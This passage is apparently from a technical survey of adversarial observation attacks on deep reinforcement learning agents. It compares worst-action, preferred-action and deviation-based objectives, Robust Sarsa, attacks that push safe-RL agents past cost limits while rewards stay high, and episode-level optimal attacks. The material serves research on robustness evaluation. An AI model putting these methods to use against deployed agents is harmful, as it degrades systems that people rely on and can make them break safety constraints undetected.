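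Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | ν(sₜ)), summed over time steps t.

Only the log-probability depends on the altered observation, while Q is evaluated at the true state sₜ. This Q-function measures the victim's expected return under attack, so it includes the effect of later perturbations, which an ordinary DQN's Q-values leave out.

### When the Q-values are wrong

The attack's success depends on how accurately the Q-values rank the actions. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the Q-values close to their optimal values. They note that this holds in the limit when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, but that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks.

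The lowest Q-value is particularly uncertain because a trained agent takes its lowest-ranked action only when it explores at random, so training includes few examples of what happens afterwards. When the ball in Pong is moving away from the agent's paddle, all the actions may be worth about the same, and estimation error can determine which one ranks last. If the lowest-ranked action is harmless, the attacker uses the whole budget to force a harmless move. The preferred-action objective depends less on this part of the ranking because it only needs the top action to be good.

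*Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports that ordinarily trained agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately than agents trained to resist adversarial inputs. A worst-action attack may therefore choose less damaging targets against a robustly trained agent, and an evaluation that uses only this attack could overstate how much the training has helped.

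Zhang and colleagues describe three weaknesses of attacks that use the critic from training. A critic that is poorly trained, or whose gradients are uninformative, misleads the attacker. The critic is also a by-product of training that the agent no longer needs once it starts to act. Finally, some methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), don't learn a Q-function, only V(s), an estimate of how good a state is. An attacker can look for an observation with a low V, but that value again measures how good it is to be in another state. Against a DQN only the first weakness remains, because the victim chooses its actions with the Q-function itself.

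### Refitting the Q-function: Robust Sarsa

An attacker who distrusts the critic can train a new one. The victim's policy is fixed, so its Q-function is an ordinary quantity to estimate from a record of its play. Zhang and colleagues do this with Sarsa, a method named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Their attack, Robust Sarsa, minimises

Σ [ rᵢ + γ · Q(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]² + λ · Σ max ( Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) )²,

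where both sums run over recorded steps i and the maximum runs over actions â close to aᵢ.

The first sum resembles the DQN training rule, but it uses the action aᵢ′ that the agent took next instead of the action with the highest Q-value. The new network therefore estimates the value of the policy the agent follows, including its mistakes.

The second sum is a smoothness penalty with weight λ. The record contains only actions that the agent chose, so it does not determine the values of neighbouring actions. Without the penalty, the fitted network may show a steep drop in value right beside aᵢ that corresponds to no real loss of reward, and an attacker who followed it would gain nothing. The penalty flattens such drops. "Close" means, for example, within 0.05 in the max norm when actions run from 0 to 1. Training expands the neighbourhood from zero to its full size and replaces the exact maximum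 with a convex relaxation, which gives a guaranteed upper bound on a network's output over a set of inputs. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the corrected update.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Hopper and Walker2d, which simulate a one-legged and a two-legged robot. They used a max-norm budget of 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d on normalised observations. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents with no special protection. The "existing critic" is V(s) for PPO and a true Q-function for DDPG.

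| Task and victim | No attack | Existing critic | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 2,504 | 1,362 | 606 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 1,301 | 951 | 959 |

An attack that relies on a weak critic can make a fragile agent appear robust. The Walker2d agent trained with PPO looks almost immune when the attacker uses the value function V(s), but Robust Sarsa removes about 80% of its return. On a pendulum-balancing task, a DDPG agent kept its perfect score of 1,000 when the attack used the agent's own critic, but fell to 92 under Robust Sarsa.

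The smoothness penalty accounts for a large part of the effect in three of the four rows and made no difference in the last. Against a PPO agent controlling a simulated humanoid, the version without the penalty did more damage, leaving a return of 716 compared with 1,036. Zhang and colleagues also tried several values of λ and kept the one that hurt the agent most, so some of Robust Sarsa's lead may come from having had more attempts. Refitting the critic did not always work better than using the existing one. In Ant, a four-legged robot task, the attack using DDPG's own critic reduced the return to 187, while Robust Sarsa reduced it only to 336.

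Zhang and colleagues designed Robust Sarsa for continuous actions, and it does not apply directly to a DQN. A DQN that always takes its highest-ranked action provides no data on the returns from its other actions, which the attacker needs. Robust Sarsa's penalty also smooths values across neighbouring actions, and a DQN's actions have no natural neighbours. An attacker could first perturb the observations to make the victim try other actions, then fit a separate Q-function to the results.

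### Steering towards predicted cost

The worst action need not be the one with the least reward. Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a second signal, a cost for breaking constraints such as a speed limit, and trains it to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attack such agents with separate critics for reward, Q_r, and cost, Q_c. Their maximum-cost attacker looks for the permitted observation that maximises

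the average of Q_c(s, a), with a drawn from π(· | s + δ).

As in the corrected attack on reward, the critic reads the true state and only the policy reads the altered observation.

Another attacker tested, the maximum-reward attacker, uses Q_r instead of Q_c and so pushes the agent towards what ordinary training would reward. The best policy that respects the cost threshold has the highest return possible within it, so any policy with a higher return must break the constraint. An attacker who raises the return above that level has therefore made the agent unsafe. A monitor that looks for falling rewards would not detect this.

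The tests used simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots that had learned to run fast or follow a circle within safety limits. In the car-running task, the average cost rose from 0.16 to 184 under both attackers, while the return rose from 561 to 625. When the four-legged robot ran, the maximum-cost attacker raised its cost from 1.3 to 66, but the maximum-reward attacker raised it to 121. The maximum-reward attacker caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attacker in three of the six tasks. It did not always keep the return high, however. When a drone flew in a circle, the return fell from 707 to 122.

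Oddly, an attacker who maximises cost directly causes less of it, possibly because a well-trained safe agent rarely breaks its constraints. A cost critic that learns from the agent's behaviour then has few violations to learn from and estimates them poorly. An attack designed only to change the agent's actions as much as possible lowered the return but hardly raised the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of reward may have kept the agent away from the dangerous regions.

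### When the worst action is out of reach

Even with accurate Q-values, the attacker may lack the budget to reach the worst action. Suppose the budget in the three-action example is 0.02 instead of 0.1. The step towards C keeps its direction but is a fifth as long, which gives Q-values of about 0.917 for A, 0.903 for B and 0.680 for C. The victim still takes A and loses nothing. The preferred-action step of the same size gives about 0.887 for A and 0.959 for B, so the victim takes B and loses 0.1.

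| Budget | Preferred-action step | Worst-action step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | takes B, loses 0.1 | takes A, loses 0 |
| 0.05 | takes B, loses 0.1 | takes B, loses 0.1 |
| 0.10 | takes B, loses 0.1 | takes C, loses 0.4 |

At 0.02, the worst-action step changes almost only the third input, which raises C and lowers A but leaves B where it was. C starts 0.4 behind A and remains well behind. B starts only 0.1 behind, and the preferred-action step closes that gap by also changing the second input. If the definition that Pattanaik and colleagues use is applied to the softmax probabilities, the failed step still counts as an attack because C's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.28, even though this doesn't change the victim's action.

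Pattanaik and colleagues prove that minimising J gives a_w the highest possible probability. The proof relies only on the logarithm being an increasing function, and it does not guarantee that a_w comes first. With a budget of 0.07, some permitted perturbations make the victim take C, the smallest being 0.061. Yet at T = 1 the perturbation that maximises C's softmax probability leaves B ahead by about 0.006. This happens because pushing A further down still raises C's softmax probability, even when only B remains ahead of C. A lower temperature puts more weight on the leading rival and removes this error, provided that the attacker recomputes the gradient as the lead changes.

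The harsher target can therefore fail where the milder one works. The attacker cannot tell which case applies from the Q-values alone, because it also depends on how strongly each Q-value responds to the input. Trying both takes little computation. The attacker can compute a perturbation for each possible target action, run the victim's network on all of them, and keep the one that produces the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. This selects B at a budget of 0.02 and C at 0.1. As with the margin objective, the method takes one calculation for each rival action, and the choice among them still depends on the Q-values being accurate.

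## Maximising the change in the network's outputs

The preferred-action and worst-action objectives both rely on a judgement about which actions are good. An attacker who uses the deviation objective makes no such judgement, and simply tries to make the victim's outputs on the altered observation differ as much as possible from its outputs on the true one:

maximise D(s, s + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

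where D is some measure of difference. This suits an attacker who has no trustworthy Q-function, for instance because the victim is a PPO agent whose training produced only V(s). The attacker assumes that a trained agent behaves well, so behaving very differently should cost it reward. Whether it does depends on the choice of D, and measures that work on robots with continuous actions can fail completely on a DQN.

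### The distance between Q-value vectors

The most direct measure for a DQN treats its Q-values as a list of numbers and takes the Euclidean distance between the old list and the new one:

D = √( Σ [Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s, a)]² ), summed over all actions a.

In the three-action example, the first input moves every Q-value with a slope of 10, so the distance grows by √300 ≈ 17.3 per unit of perturbation. Perturbing only the other two inputs gives at most √48 ≈ 6.9. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on the first input, with δ = (±0.1, 0, 0). All three Q-values rise or fall together by 1, the largest change the budget allows, and the victim still takes A.

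Real Q-networks probably share this weakness. The Q-values of different actions in one state have a large common part, because they all depend on how good the state is. An attacker can greatly change that part by making the agent's position look better or worse, without changing how the actions rank.

Subtracting the average Q-value from each list before comparing them removes the common part. The first input then has no effect on the objective, and the best perturbations are (0, 0.071, 0.071) and its negative. The positive perturbation lowers A to 0.43 and raises B to 1.18, so the victim takes B. The negative one raises A to 1.57 and lowers B to 0.62, so the victim still takes A, by a wider margin than before. Both change the centred Q-values by a distance of 0.69, so the objective scores them equally even though only the positive one changes the victim's action.

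### Comparing action distributions

Other measures compare the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions. Write p(a) for the probability of action a on the true observation and p′(a) for its probability on the altered one. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p′(a) − p(a)|.

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

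KL = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / p′(a) ).

It is also 0 for identical distributions but has no upper limit.

A DQN gives its top-ranked action a probability of 1. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the total variation is then 0 if the victim's action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Maximising it therefore means making the victim choose any other action, which is the same as the preferred-action objective. KL divergence also jumps, from 0 to infinity, when the action changes, so both measures need the softmax with temperature T to have a usable gradient.

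With a softmax, KL is closely related to the cross-entropy that Huang and colleagues used. Apart from a constant, KL equals −Σ p(a) log p′(a), while the preferred-action loss is −log p′(a*). The KL attacker tries to make every action less likely, weighted by its original probability. As T falls, p concentrates on a* and the two losses become the same.

### The maximal action difference attack

Zhang and colleagues built the maximal action difference (MAD) attack for PPO and DDPG agents with continuous actions. A PPO agent's network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean. If the covariance matrix C of this distribution does not depend on the observation, the KL divergence simplifies to

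KL = ½ · [μ(s + δ) − μ(s)]ᵀ C⁻¹ [μ(s + δ) − μ(s)].

This is a squared distance between the two mean actions, and it gives more weight to the components that the agent normally controls precisely.

A DDPG agent outputs a single action with no randomness, so even a slight change to that action gives a total variation of 1. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by imagining a little normally distributed noise around each action. For small changes, the total variation then grows in proportion to the distance between the actions, so the attacker can maximise the squared distance. A torque of 0.51 is close to a torque of 0.50, but a DQN's actions, such as "left", "right" and "fire", have no such distances between them.

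The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for PPO agents with no special protection. Each simulated robot faced random noise and the MAD attack with the same budget.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 |

The attack removed more than three quarters of the humanoid's return, but it hurt the two-legged walker no more than random noise did. Robust Sarsa, the attack with a refitted critic, removed about 80% of the walker's return with the same budget, so the walker was not robust. Either the first attack's search found only small changes in the walker's actions, or the changes it found were mostly harmless.

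For their DQN tests, Zhang and colleagues did not use MAD. They used PGD on the preferred-action cross-entropy.

### No gradient at the starting point

An attacker who starts at the true observation and follows the gradient of the KL divergence goes nowhere. For a softmax over Q-values, the gradient is

∇KL = (1/T) · Σ (p′(a) − p(a)) · ∇Q(s + δ, a).

At δ = 0 the two distributions are equal, so the KL divergence between them is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so this is a minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. FGSM, which uses the sign of the gradient, therefore returns δ = 0, and PGD started at s stays there. The squared distance between Q-values has the same problem. The preferred-action loss avoids it because its label gives a* a probability of 1, which the softmax never quite reaches, so the prediction differs from the label even at δ = 0.

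One remedy is to start from a random point near s. Another, used in the MAD attack, is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

1. Compute the gradient of −KL at the current observation.
2. Add a normally distributed random number to each entry, scaled by √(2/(βη)), where η is the step size and a larger β means less noise.
3. Under a max-norm budget, keep only the signs.
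4. Move each input by η against its sign, and clip the result to the permitted range.

On the first pass the gradient is zero, so the signs are entirely random. From the second pass on, the observation has moved off the minimum, so the gradient can affect the signs.

The random start can also decide whether the attack does any harm. Close to s, KL is almost the same for δ and −δ, so the attacker climbs whichever side the start happens to be on. In the three-action example at T = 1, there are two peaks:

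| Peak | KL | Altered Q-values of A, B, C | Victim takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ ≈ (0, 0.077, 0.064) | 0.079 | 0.44, 1.21, 0.86 | B |
| δ ≈ −(0, 0.075, 0.066) | 0.089 | 1.56, 0.60, 0.34 | A |

The higher peak is harmless because it raises the softmax probability of A, the action the victim would have taken anyway, from 0.39 to 0.60. An attack from a small random start reaches each peak about half the time. Using more restarts and keeping the perturbation with the highest KL makes the attack less likely to succeed, because that perturbation will almost always be the one that leaves the action unchanged. Total variation computed on the softmax probabilities is also higher at the harmless peak, at 0.21 compared with 0.17 at the other.

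Lowering the temperature solves this. Suppose again that the Q-values and their slopes are 100 times as large, with T still at 1. A's softmax probability is already 0.99995, so making the victim more certain of A can raise KL to only about 0.004, while making it take B raises KL to about 79. At low temperatures, the KL attack works on a DQN because it becomes the preferred-action attack. At any temperature, the attacker can also run the victim on each candidate and discard those that don't change the action.

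### How much reward can a deviation cost?

The theoretical case for the deviation objective is an upper bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for the value an agent can lose. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the most damaging permitted attack. Then

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max TV,

where the maximum on the left runs over all states, and the one on the right over all states and all permitted observations in each. The constant is

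α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|,

where max|R| is the size of the largest possible reward. The proof adds two effects of a changed policy. The agent collects different rewards in the states it would have visited anyway, and it also drifts into different states. The second effect contributes the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, Zhang and colleagues then replace it with √(KL/2), which is never smaller.

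With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The discounted return always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation is below about 0.01 in every state. For a DQN, the total variation is 1 if the attacker can change the action in even one state, and the bound is then 99 times the largest possible loss. If the attacker can't change any action, the bound is trivially zero.

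The constant is large because small deviations can greatly reduce an agent's value in some environments. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it presses a certain button, and −1 per step from then on. An agent that never presses it has a value of 100. If an attacker raises the probability of pressing it from 0 to 0.001 per step, the value falls to about 81.8, a loss of 18.2, which is close to the bound of 19.8. For much rarer presses, the loss approaches 20,000 times their probability, so the published α is about 1% too small. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025), a study of attacks on teams of agents, proves a similar bound. For a single agent, its derivation gives the constant 2 · max|R|/(1 − γ)², which is exactly 20,000 here.

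The attacker needs a lower bound, which would guarantee that a large deviation causes a large loss. Neither proof provides one, and none can exist in general. If a game ignores the fire button, for example, "up" and "up and fire" have the same effect, so an attacker who makes the agent switch between them achieves a total variation of 1 without reducing the agent's reward. The upper bound is more useful to a defender, because an agent whose action probabilities barely change under attack can't lose much.

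Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other. The best ordinary policy is worth 100 without an attack and 0 with one. A policy that picks its actions at random, whatever it observes, is worth 50 in both cases.

### Cross-entropy with the original policy

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed a measure that looks much like KL but behaves very differently. The attacker maximises

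H = −Σ p′(a) · log p(a),

the cross-entropy between the altered and the original policy. Here the altered probabilities are the weights and the original ones are inside the logarithm. H is large when the victim is likely to take actions that it originally considered improbable.

Wang's aim was to push the agent towards low-value actions without a Q-function. Suppose that a policy has the highest expected value possible while keeping at least a certain amount of randomness. Its probabilities are then a softmax of its Q-values with some temperature μ, so log p(a) equals Q(s, a)/μ minus a constant. Substituting this into H gives

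H = −(1/μ) · Σ p′(a) · Q(s, a) + constant.

Maximising H is therefore equivalent to minimising the expected Q-value of the victim's action, with the Q-values correctly evaluated in the true state. However, a trained PPO agent is not guaranteed to satisfy the softmax relation. Its probabilities for poor actions may depend more on when training suppressed those actions than on how bad they are.

For a DQN the relation holds by construction, because the attacker computes p from the Q-values. H is then an attack on value, so calling it a deviation measure is misleading. H can fall when the policy changes, if the victim becomes more certain of its best action. For the same reason, H is not at a minimum at the true observation, and the attacker has a gradient from the start.

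In the three-action example at T = 1, the first gradient step gives δ ≈ (0, 0.031, 0.095), and the Q-values become about 0.49 for A, 1.03 for B and 0.98 for C. The victim takes B and loses 0.1 by its own estimate. With further steps, the attacker reaches the optimum near (0, 0.010, 0.099), where C's Q-value is 0.06 higher than B's, so the victim takes C and loses 0.4.

Wang writes that the attack turns into the worst-action attack when the policy becomes deterministic. This is true if the perturbation budget is large enough to make the victim take the worst action. If it isn't, minimising the expected Q-value still leads to the worst action that the budget allows, while the worst-action loss keeps promoting an action that the victim will never take. Wang also says that the attack is certain to produce the worst action, but no attacker with a limited budget can guarantee that.

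The tests used PPO agents on three Atari games. Each attack took seven PGD steps and could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 grey levels. Returns are averages over 2,500 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Preferred action | Worst action | Cross-entropy H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 766 | 524 | 542 |

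H did more damage than the preferred-action attack in all three games, but more than the worst-action attack only in Space Invaders. In these tests, the worst-action attacker also worked without a Q-function and targeted the action to which the policy gave the lowest probability. Against adversarially trained agents, H produced the lowest return in seven of nine combinations of game and training method. The printed algorithm maximises −H instead of H, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the sign of the loss.

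Wang also examined how much the attack's random starting point matters. Wang ran the attack from 50 random points on each of 50,000 observations per game and compared the resulting policies. For ordinarily trained agents, the largest KL divergence between any two policies was often high, so the same attack on the same frame could produce very different behaviour. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD's final loss hardly depends on the starting point. The two results are compatible because perturbations with similar losses can lead to different actions.

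### Bhattacharyya distance and DAPGD

A common way to attack agents with continuous actions is to draw one action from the policy at s and one at the altered observation, then increase the squared difference between them. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that a gradient based on single draws is noisy and reveals only local weaknesses, since the agent can often compensate with a neighbouring action. Their attack, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), compares the whole distributions with the Bhattacharyya distance:

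BD = −ln ∫ √( p(a) · p′(a) ) da.

The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which gives a distance of 0, and it approaches 0 as they separate, so the distance grows without limit. For discrete actions a sum replaces the integral.

The attacker first adds normally distributed noise of scale 0.001 to each input to avoid the zero gradient, then takes 50 or 100 signed gradient steps of size 2/255 within a max-norm budget of 0.1. The attacker is supposed to clip the change to this budget after each step. However, the printed algorithm adds the clipped change to the altered observation instead of to the original observation s, so following it literally would exceed the budget.

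Duan and colleagues trained TRPO agents to drive a simulated racing car in three tasks: reaching a goal, circling and pressing buttons. The car has two continuous controls, velocity and steering angle. They compared DAPGD with seven attacks adapted from image classification, including FGSM, PGD and versions with momentum. For each task, the table gives the average reward in the best result for DAPGD and for its strongest competitor.

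| Task | No attack | Strongest other attack | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best competing attack, averaged over the tasks. Most of that comes from the button task, where the advantage was 44.7%, compared with 6.5% in the goal task and 4.8% in the circle task. The 0.4-point difference in the goal task is smaller than the reported spread of either result. After the agents had extra training against PGD, the average advantage was 25.38%, ranging from 5.6% in the circle task to 49% in the goal task.

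It is less clear that the Bhattacharyya distance deserves the credit. Duan and colleagues also tried KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and the Wasserstein distance, and found the Bhattacharyya distance strongest at every number of steps. Yet for two normal distributions with the same covariance C,

BD = ⅛ · [μ(s + δ) − μ(s)]ᵀ C⁻¹ [μ(s + δ) − μ(s)],

which is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The two gradients then have the same signs everywhere, and an attacker who uses only the signs takes identical steps. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also depends only on this weighted distance and increases with it. In many TRPO implementations the covariance doesn't depend on the observation. If that was the case here, the differences between these three measures must come from the random starts or from numerical details. Comparing whole distributions may still be better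 than comparing single draws, but the MAD attack had already done so.

Duan and colleagues say the method also suits discrete actions, but they tested it only on continuous ones. On a DQN it would need a softmax and would have the same problem as KL. In the three-action example at T = 1, the Bhattacharyya distance is larger at the harmless peak (0.022) than at the harmful one (0.019).

### Adding a value term

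If the attacker has a Q-function but doesn't fully trust it, one option is to combine it with a deviation measure. Zhang and colleagues minimised

w · Q(s, π(s + δ)) − (1 − w) · KL,

with Q taken from Robust Sarsa. The weight w should keep the two terms roughly balanced, so the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried several values and reported the lowest return. For the PPO agents, the combination lowered the humanoid's return from 1,036 under Robust Sarsa alone to 884, and Hopper's from 779 to 734. For Walker2d it made no real difference, with 927 compared with 914.

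Guo and colleagues use a similar loss against teams of simulated predators chasing prey. Their attack, SAJA, first alters the observations of some team members and then also alters the actions they choose. In the observation phase, the attacker maximises

−0.01 · Q(s + δ, a′) + 0.99 · ‖a′ − a‖₂,

where a is the team's original action and a′ its action on the altered observations. The critic reads the altered state here, which is the error that Zhang and colleagues corrected in the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues.

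Guo and colleagues compared the combined loss with versions that relied almost entirely on one term. The combined loss gave the lowest team reward in 12 of 15 tests on adversarially trained teams. It beat the better single-term version by at most 5 points, on rewards between about 110 and 320. With 2,500 episodes per result and a spread of 70 to 100 points between episodes, chance alone could produce differences of 2 or 3 points. The action-distance version did better than the Q-value version in 10 of the 15 tests, perhaps partly because the Q-value version used the wrong state.

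Combining the two terms also helps with the distance term's zero gradient at the true observation. SAJA starts there, so the Q-term alone determines the first step. Even a Q-term weight of one in a million is enough, because the attacker uses only the gradient's sign. After the first step, the distance term pushes the action further from the original.

A value term can likewise determine which of the two KL peaks is higher in the three-action example. The expected Q-value of the victim's action, computed from the softmax probabilities, is 0.82 at the harmful peak and 0.91 at the harmless one. KL is only 0.01 higher at the harmless peak, so subtracting the expected Q-value, with about an eighth of the weight given to KL, is enough to make the harmful peak higher.

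### When change is a good stand-in for harm

The size of the deviation matches the harm most closely when the agent already acts almost optimally and its return falls steadily as it moves away from the best action. The agent in the one-dimensional example from the worst-action section meets the second condition but not the first, because it always overshoots the best action. Shifting its observation by 0.1 in either direction changes its action by the same amount, but one direction corrects the error and the other doubles it.

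Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that attacks that move a policy's actions further also reduce its reward more. They tested four attacks on the observations of one team of three predators, two of them combined with changes to the actions, and measured how far each attack moved the team's final actions. The further an attack moved the actions, the less reward the team received. But four attacks on one team are a small sample, and the gradient attack on observations alone moved the actions less than random noise did, although its loss was weighted almost entirely towards moving them. A poor result from a deviation attack may therefore mean only that the search failed. In other tasks, the kind of change matters more than its size. In the safe-driving tests of Liu and colleagues, an attack that maximised the change in the agent's actions reduced the return but caused few safety violations.

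Sun and colleagues consider all the policies that an attacker can induce with permitted perturbations, and call a policy outermost if no other inducible policy lies further from the original policy in the same direction. They prove that there is always an optimal attack that produces an outermost policy. An attacker who knows the right direction should therefore push the victim's policy as far as possible along it. The theorem does not identify that direction, and the direction in which the policy can be pushed furthest may be harmless, as in the three-action example.

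Distance does not matter for a DQN, because once the victim takes a different action, its policy in that state has moved as far towards that action as it can. The attacker only has to choose which action to induce. A deviation measure with a softmax determines this choice indirectly, through the temperature and the slopes of the Q-values. An attacker with access to the network can read the Q-values directly, so deviation is mainly useful against a DQN when its Q-values rank the actions badly. Even then, choosing the replacement action well requires some other estimate of how much return the victim would lose by taking each action.

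## Minimising reward over a whole episode

An attacker who perturbs every observation needs to know how much return the victim will collect after each action while the attack continues. The return objective accounts for later perturbations, whereas a DQN's Q-values leave them out and can badly mislead the attacker.

### A two-step example

Suppose a victim starts in a state with two actions, L and R. L ends the episode with a reward of 5. R gives no immediate reward but leads to a second state, where the correct action earns 6 and the wrong one earns 0. Rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can change the victim's action in either state.

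In the first state the victim's Q-values are 5 for L and 6 for R, so it prefers R. An attacker who handles each step separately makes it take L under any of the single-step objectives, because L is both the worst action and the only alternative to R. The victim collects 5 instead of 6 and the episode ends, so the attacker cannot perturb the observation in the second state, where a perturbation could have done far more damage.

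An attacker who plans ahead leaves the first observation alone. The victim takes R, then the attacker makes it choose the wrong action in the second state, and the victim collects 0. Given this later attack, R is worth 0 and L is worth 5, which reverses the ranking in the victim's Q-values.

### Counterexamples to the single-step objectives

Sun and colleagues use small environments to prove that the single-step objectives can miss the strongest attack. In most of their examples, the victim samples its actions, so the attacker shifts the action probabilities instead of switching the action.

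In the two-step example, suppose the victim takes R with probability 0.9 and the correct second action with probability 0.95. The attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 0.3. Under attack, the second state is worth 0.65 × 6 = 3.9, which is less than the 5 from L. An attacker with the preferred-action objective lowers the probability of R to 0.8, so the victim's expected return is 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.12. The strongest attacker raises the probability of R to 1, which reduces the expected return to 3.9. The best attack therefore makes the victim more certain of its preferred action in the first state. Both shifts in that state have the same total variation, so an attacker that uses this measure to maximise deviation has no reason to choose the more harmful one.

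In the counterexample to the worst-action objective, the victim chooses between two branches and then between two final rewards. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 0 in the first branch and 4 and 3 in the second. The victim's Q-values for the branches are then 10 and 4. An attacker who relies on these Q-values forces the victim into the second branch and makes it take the 3. An attacker who plans ahead lets the victim enter the first branch and makes it take the 0.

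Sun and colleagues also consider an attacker who ranks actions by their value under the worst possible policy instead of the victim's own. This fails for a different reason. If three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1, the attacker raises the probability of the last, but the objective does not depend on which of the others loses probability. Taking it from the best action lowers the victim's return more than taking it from the middle one. This problem does not arise with a DQN if the attacker can make it take the worst action, because all the probability then moves to that action.

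These proofs differ in strength. For the preferred-action objective, Sun and colleagues give an environment in which no optimal solution is the strongest attack. For the other objectives, they claim only that at least one optimal solution is not the strongest attack. The proofs don't show how often such situations arise in real games.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues extend this to a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), written

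(S, A, B, R, p, γ).

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function, p(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and γ the discount factor. The new element is B(s), the set of observations that the attacker may show the victim in state s. If a norm limits the perturbation δ to a budget ε, B(s) contains every s + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker is a function ν that maps each state s to one observation ν(s) in B(s). The victim draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same throughout the episode. They note that the usual attacks satisfy this because the victim's weights don't change. The attacker gains nothing by choosing ν(s) at random, since an optimal deterministic attacker always exists.

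For a fixed victim, the value of a state under the strongest attack satisfies a Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′) ].

The minimum runs over the observations ŝ in B(s), the first sum over actions a, and the second over next states s′. The altered observation appears only in the victim's policy, while the true state determines the reward and the next state, as in the corrected worst-action attack.

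The equation becomes simpler for a DQN, which takes one action for each observation. Write I(s) for the set of actions that some permitted observation makes the victim take in state s. Then

Ṽ(s) = min E[ r + γ · Ṽ(s′) ], with the minimum over actions a in I(s).

This condition has the same form as the one a DQN is trained to satisfy, but with a minimum in place of the maximum and a restricted set of actions. In the two-step example, the second state has the value min(6, 0) = 0, and the first has min(5, 0) = 0. If the attacker's budget were too small to change the action in the second state, that state's value would be 6. The first state would then have the value min(5, 6) = 5, and forcing L would be the best attack.

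Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly leads to the right answer from any starting guess. Each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. The attacker needs the transition probabilities and a list of all the states, so the method is feasible for a small grid but not for Atari frames.

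Each Atari observation contains four frames, three of which the victim has already seen. If the attacker can alter only new frames, each change remains in the observation for three more steps. The best perturbation then depends on the attacker's earlier changes as well as on the true state. The Bellman equation still applies if the state includes those recent changes.

Finding the strongest attacker is a standard problem only while the victim's policy stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues show that when the policy can vary, a stochastic policy can do better against its strongest attacker than any deterministic policy does against its own. In some state-adversarial Markov decision processes (SA-MDPs), no policy is best in every state.

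### Why the attacker has to learn by trial and error

An attacker could keep the step-by-step method but correct the Q-values. It would run the attack, estimate new Q-values from the victim's play under attack, and use them to choose the next round of perturbations. This is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, and with exact estimates it reaches the strongest attack. In the two-step example, one correction is enough. The value of R falls from 6 to 0 once it includes the later attack, so the attacker stops forcing L.

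But the victim always takes L under the original attack, so a record of its play contains no data about the second state. The attacker can discover that the second state is a trap only if it sometimes tries a perturbation that looks worse. This need to explore makes the search for the strongest attacker a reinforcement-learning problem.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, set the problem up in these terms. Because the victim's weights are fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of its environment. The resulting MDP has the following parts:

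- The state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the victim.
- The attacker's reward is minus the victim's reward.
- The next state depends on s and on the action that the victim takes on seeing ŝ.

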